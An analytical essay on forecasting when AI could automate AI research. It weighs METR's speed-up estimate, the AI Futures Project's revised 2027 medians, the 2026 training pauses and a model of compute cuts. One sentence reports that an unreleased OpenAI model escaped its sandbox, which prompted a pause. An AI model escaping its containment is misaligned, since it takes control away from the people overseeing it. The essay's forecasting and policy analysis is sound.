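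The best public models don't show a doubling either. Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to its pace since late 2024. This fits the view that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals after a slow start. It could also fit METR's view, because companies keep their newest models private and Anthropic may have moved ahead.

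Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, objects that all these indices measure tidy tasks with clear answers. He estimates that on real work inside the companies, AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Time horizons inferred from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing slowly, which means that the gap is widening.

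Naam's data and METR's can both be right. Anthropic's researchers said that AI mostly speeds up their work as an assistant, with people still in charge. An assistant that reliably handles 15 minutes of work at a time could save a lot of effort, even though nobody could leave it alone for a week. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work for long periods without supervision. Naam's figures are therefore much more useful for estimating how soon AI could take over research than for judging whether research has sped up.

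Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and growth in other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's confidence that compute wasn't responsible, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. A company could also have hired more people, bought more data or run more experiments. If such inputs caused most of the acceleration, progress would slow when their growth slowed, whereas a speed-up caused by AI might strengthen as the models improve.

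### Was the November revision too large?

Partly hidden evidence should still affect a forecast, but the forecaster has to allow for the chance that it is misleading. The filtered model leaves out that chance because it treats the speed-up of 1.7 as certain.

Suppose a forecaster starts with Kokotajlo's 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and METR would reach an estimate like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 15% of the time if it were much smaller, for example because Anthropic was catching up. The estimate is then four times as likely if the speed-up is real, so the odds rise from 1 to 24 to 4 to 24, and the probability rises from 4% to only 14%.

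That is probably too low, because the 4% came from a model whose authors knew it could be wrong. A forecaster who allowed for that might have started at 20%, and the same evidence would raise the probability to 50%.

The forecaster next estimates how much the speed-up matters. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% if AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times, and 10% if it has not. Raising the probability of the speed-up from 20% to 50% then raises the forecast from 20% to 35%. This is a large revision, but the median remains in 2028 or later. To reach a median in 2027, the forecaster would have to be at least 80% sure of the speed-up, or expect it to lead to automated research sooner.

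These numbers are only illustrative, and the people who know the evidence best might choose higher ones. But they show why METR's report can justify a big change without justifying the group's new medians. Given the evidence available to outsiders in November, Lifland had good reason to move his 2030 date much earlier, but moving it to 2027 required treating METR's central estimate as nearly certain and assuming that gains on well-specified tasks would carry over to the rest of research.

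Keeping the old forecast until Anthropic publishes all its evidence is no safer than revising it, because that means acting as though METR had found nothing. A better approach is to publish the new central date with the date the forecaster would give if METR's figure were 1.3, or if AI accounted for only half the acceleration. Readers could then see how much the forecast depends on evidence they can't check.

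### What would settle the argument?

The most useful figure would be the compute Anthropic now needs to match one of its older models, relative to what that model originally took, measured every few months. This would track algorithmic progress more directly than a benchmark index. Repeating the measurement at several model sizes would show whether the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach's group found for earlier years. The company could publish the ratios without explaining how it achieved the gains.

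Anthropic could also publish how often its agents complete real research tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI has done. If AI is close to taking over research, the length of the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time should rise quickly, not just the length of those they complete 50% of the time. The AI Futures Project's dates would be hard to defend if the 80% figure for Anthropic's agents also stayed at around 15 minutes.

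A company could find out how much of the acceleration AI is causing by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a month and comparing their results with those of other teams. This would slow some research and miss effects that take longer to appear. But it wouldn't rely on people guessing how productive they would be without AI, which is the main weakness of the staff surveys. Random assignment would also avoid the problem in METR's earlier study, where people who expected AI to help were reluctant to join.

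The next few models will test whether the speedup lasts. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise 10 points a year and has risen 19 in the past year. If the extra 9 points were a one-off jump, the index should rise by about 5 points over the next six months. If the growth rate has changed, it should rise by 9 or 10, and by more if AI's contribution is still increasing. Lifland and colleagues could publish now how far each result would move their dates, so readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the next revision was also a reaction to the latest report.

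## Should AI forecasts include a deliberate slowdown, or state it as a condition?

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but only if companies and governments don't deliberately go much slower. The group first applied a condition like this to all its forecasts in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that the group hadn't been clear about what its dates meant. The group's supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. From then on, the forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the group considered more informative than estimating how likely various levels of slowdown were.

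Adopting such a condition changes the published date even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a slowdown, a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. The median is the start of 2029. If the forecaster also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone past 2030, the unconditional median is about September 2029. Switching to the August rule would make the published date eight months earlier, even with no new evidence.

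Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier by about that much between April and August. The authors didn't identify which of them had previously allowed for a slowdown, so outsiders can't tell whether the new rule accounts for any of the change. They could have settled this by restating the April medians under the new rule.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Taken literally, the August condition failed almost immediately. Two days after the update, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Other delays followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

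| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, but a successor was out by late November |
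| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks in the summer for the riskier tasks |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. Even if all progress at the company had stopped on those days, its milestones would slip by less than a month. The AI Futures Project's November medians are up to six months apart, so a caveat is enough for these pauses.

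OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which could have taken months. It resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Someone revising a forecast in mid-October would have thought that training was still paused.

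Anthropic's delay is longer and was still in force in early December. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training a new model, to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment with human values. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

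The slowdown could delay AI progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and the January model can use their results. The delay could also be longer, because the transferred staff may not return to their old work when pretraining starts.

The effect of one company's delay on a milestone also depends on its rivals. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for three months, a rival will reach the milestone first, and the milestone will slip by only two months. Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. On those figures, one company acting alone could delay the first superhuman AI researcher by only a few months. All the US companies together could delay it by about a year at most, unless China slowed down too. These limits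 may be somewhat higher if rivals depend on copying the leader, because they would slow down when the leader did.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. By late November OpenAI had released its 6.2 models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. A cancelled release lowers any trend fitted to public models, but the company may still use the model in its own research. It therefore matters much more for forecasts of public benchmark scores than for forecasts of when a company will build a superhuman AI researcher, which it could do without releasing anything.

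### Is a larger slowdown likely?

All these delays were voluntary, and most were short. Several people with influence over AI now want a more lasting slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he expected progress to still seem fast. He proposed a law at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

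The speed limit would initially make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait would recur with every new model, so it would be a growth shift, unlike a single pause.

The delay caused by making researchers wait 90 days to use a new model would depend on how much more it helps them than the old one. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast with the old model as with no AI, and 1.7 times as fast with the new one. In 90 days with the old model, they do work that would take 79 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 11 days. If the new model would instead let them work 3 times as fast, the wait sets them back 45 days. A fixed waiting period therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and a large effect if AI begins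 to take over research. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period.

The US government's position makes a compulsory slowdown less likely. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow the US. The White House has backed a voluntary accord with AI companies. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it would be much harder to pass than it was to propose.

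The AI Futures Project's experience is another reason to be cautious about predicting a long slowdown. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and another in which the leading company slows down for a few months. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the team tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The politics have changed since then, but a forecaster who gives a long slowdown a high probability should be able to describe how the US and China would agree to it.

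### What would happen with a tenth of the compute?

To include a slowdown, a forecaster also has to estimate how much a given restriction would delay progress. One calculation based on the AI Futures Project's model considers a company that loses 90% of its research compute, with the same percentage cut to experiments, automated researchers and the training of its main models.

Several models of AI progress multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current algorithms. This works badly for a sudden cut in compute. Reducing the total by nine-tenths would overstate the slowdown, because the company keeps its best model and can keep improving it. Slowing only the total's growth would understate the slowdown, because the calculation would apply the efficiency of every new algorithm to training runs the company finished years ago.

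The calculation avoids both problems by applying each algorithm only to the training done with it:

dK/dt = T × A

The pace of AI progress is the growth rate of K, the effective compute accumulated so far. That rate is g = TA / K, where T is the training compute used per year and A is the efficiency of the algorithms at the time.

When the company loses nine-tenths of its compute, T and g both fall to a tenth of their previous values. Then g partly recovers, because better algorithms make each year's training more valuable. If T stays at its new level, g eventually settles at the growth rate of A, which is also lower than before because the company runs fewer experiments.

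Let N be the number of times slower progress eventually becomes. To find it, compare the company with and without the cut at the same level of K:

- Research effort is smaller by a factor of 10^λ. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, λ measures how strongly experimental compute affects algorithmic progress.
- The company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same K. From g = TA / K, with T ten times smaller and g N times smaller, its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient. This makes further improvements harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^β, where β measures how quickly good ideas run out.

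Multiplying the two effects gives N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β, so:

N = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 1, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The AI Futures Project's input ranges give a median slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, the median would be about 5.

What this means for a date depends on how long the cut lasts:

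| Slowdown factor | Delay from a cut that lasts one year | Time for two years' worth of progress under a permanent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8.6 months | 7 years |
| 6 | 10 months | 12 years |
| 8 | 10.5 months | 16 years |

The uncertainty about N matters a great deal for a permanent cut but hardly at all for a temporary one, because a temporary cut loses most of the year's progress whatever N is. The delay from a one-year cut could be slightly longer than the table shows, because the pace starts at a tenth of its old level before recovering.

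The estimate probably understates the slowdown. It treats AI development as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute. It also measures the slowdown against the progress of a company whose compute and staff stay at their current levels. Companies are expanding quickly, so the slowdown relative to their actual path would be larger.

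The inputs are uncertain too. Most of the range comes from disagreement about how fast algorithms are improving now, and the estimate of how much experiments matter comes from asking AI researchers.

### Converting one forecast into the other

A forecaster who has estimated the effect of a slowdown can combine it with a probability. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 0.6 without a slowdown and 0.1 with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 0.25. The unconditional forecast is:

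0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475

The median date falls before the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, but after it when the forecast includes the chance of one. With these numbers, any slowdown probability above 0.2 moves the median past the end of 2027.

Two people can therefore give different probabilities without disagreeing. After the METR report, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, while the AI Futures Project's members put it above 50% if there is no substantial slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz adds that pacing or pausing AI development would make timelines longer, so his figure may allow for that possibility. If it does, someone who believed the numbers in the example would agree with both forecasts.

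A forecaster can underestimate the 0.25 by considering one month at a time. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says scenarios have this problem. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that follows the most likely outcome every month will never include it. But small chances add up, as they do with volcanic eruptions, and the chance of the event happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%.

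The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. But OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents with capable models, and Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down, so fast progress probably makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI would reach the milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody held it back. Suppose also that a slowdown has a one-in-three chance if AI is on course to reach the milestone by then, and a one-in-eight chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.25.

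But now AI reaches the milestone without a slowdown in only 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40 of futures, instead of 0.45. Adding the same 0.025 for futures with a slowdown gives 0.425. The original result was too high because it didn't account for a slowdown being most likely in the futures where it would make the most difference.

"If nobody slows AI down" can therefore mean that everyone goes as fast as possible, in which case the chance would be 0.6, or that nobody happens to slow down, in which case it would be 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. The second figure is lower because AI progress was too slow to alarm anyone in a larger share of those futures. The August condition is closer to the first meaning. To convert such a forecast, the forecaster needs to estimate how the chance of a slowdown depends on AI progress.

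### Dates that answer different questions

AI forecasts often appear side by side in the news, although they differ in more than their views of the technology. In July 2026, the forecast dates on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires a system that can control a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

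In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of experts and of forecasters with good records, known as superforecasters. The median expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, because the AI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

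In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

| Source | Date | What has to happen | How the date treats a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | Assumes no substantial one |
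| Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 | Weakly general AI | Forecasters should allow for one |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 2032 | General AI, including control of a robot | Forecasters should allow for one |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2047 or 2050 | AI better than leading professionals at nearly all mental work | Forecasters should allow for one, but the date assumes arrival before 2100 |
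| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | 2040 | Superintelligence | Assumes a long one |

These dates rest on different conditions, so a reader can't treat the middle one as the consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates exclude an outcome, late or no arrival, while the AI Futures Project's exclude a cause. The institute's headline date of 2050 is a median that assumes arrival before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% median chance. Half of that is roughly a 40% unconditional chance of arrival by 2050, although medians from a panel don't combine exactly. The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

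The 2040 date is the easiest to misread, because someone who remembers *AI 2027* could conclude from the new title that the same group had postponed its forecast by 13 years. In the scenario, the technology would have been ready in 2030, but a political decision delays it by ten years. By the estimate above, a permanent tenfold cut in compute could cause a delay that long if it began when superintelligence was two years away.

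Two forecasts that treat a slowdown the same way may still be about different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until people can no longer change what happens, and the time until they are all dead. A slowdown could change the gaps between these events as well as their dates. For example, if companies stopped using new models for research but kept selling them, AI might transform other jobs before it replaced AI researchers.

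### Who needs which number?

Like the government with the research budget, legislators deciding whether to require a waiting period need the separate forecasts. The unconditional 0.475 could mislead them, since it is lower than 0.6 partly because someone might pass a law. If they found 0.475 reassuring and dropped the law, the chance would rise back towards 0.6. Amodei faces a similar choice each time he considers extending Anthropic's delay. The AI Futures Project writes largely for people who can influence AI development, and Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same post that announced their 2027 medians. The August decision makes sense for those readers.

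Most people have no say in whether AI slows down. A student choosing a degree or a city planning a retraining scheme needs to know what is likely to happen, and a forecast that assumes no slowdown will usually give too early a date. The argument that the conditional forecast is more informative doesn't apply to these readers.

If the forecasters left out the probability of a slowdown because they understand AI better than politics, the student, like the engineer, would have to guess it with even less knowledge. The group could publish its own estimate separately or use someone else's, for example by asking Metaculus to run a question that clearly defines a slowdown.

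A forecast can also change the probability of the slowdown, since an alarming one makes action more likely. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is half the published chance of the milestone. If the forecaster publishes 0.6, the chance of a slowdown becomes 0.3 and the correct forecast falls to 0.45. Publishing 0.45 lowers the chance of a slowdown to 0.225, which raises the correct forecast to about 0.49. The number that remains correct after people have reacted to it is the solution of:

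P = 0.6 − 0.5 × (P / 2)

This gives P = 0.48. An unconditional forecast is therefore still possible despite the feedback, but the forecaster needs to know how strongly readers will react, which nobody has measured. The conditional forecast of 0.6 has the advantage of staying the same however they react.

The main disadvantage of a conditional forecast is that nobody can check it if the condition fails, and the group's wording leaves room for argument about whether it has. In August the condition was the fastest technically feasible pace, which even a two-week pause violates. In November it was "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is more practical, but the group gave no threshold for "substantial". Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay, and according to Mathur, Amodei called the delay substantial for an industry where the leaders are so close together.

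The group could define a substantial slowdown as one that sets the leading company back by more than three months in total, and publish a running estimate of the delays. If the delays were smaller, the forecast would still apply, with its date moved later by the estimated amount. Without a threshold, if 2027 ended with no superhuman AI researcher, the group could cite Anthropic's pause as the reason, and a critic could reply that a six-week delay doesn't excuse missing the date by more than six weeks.
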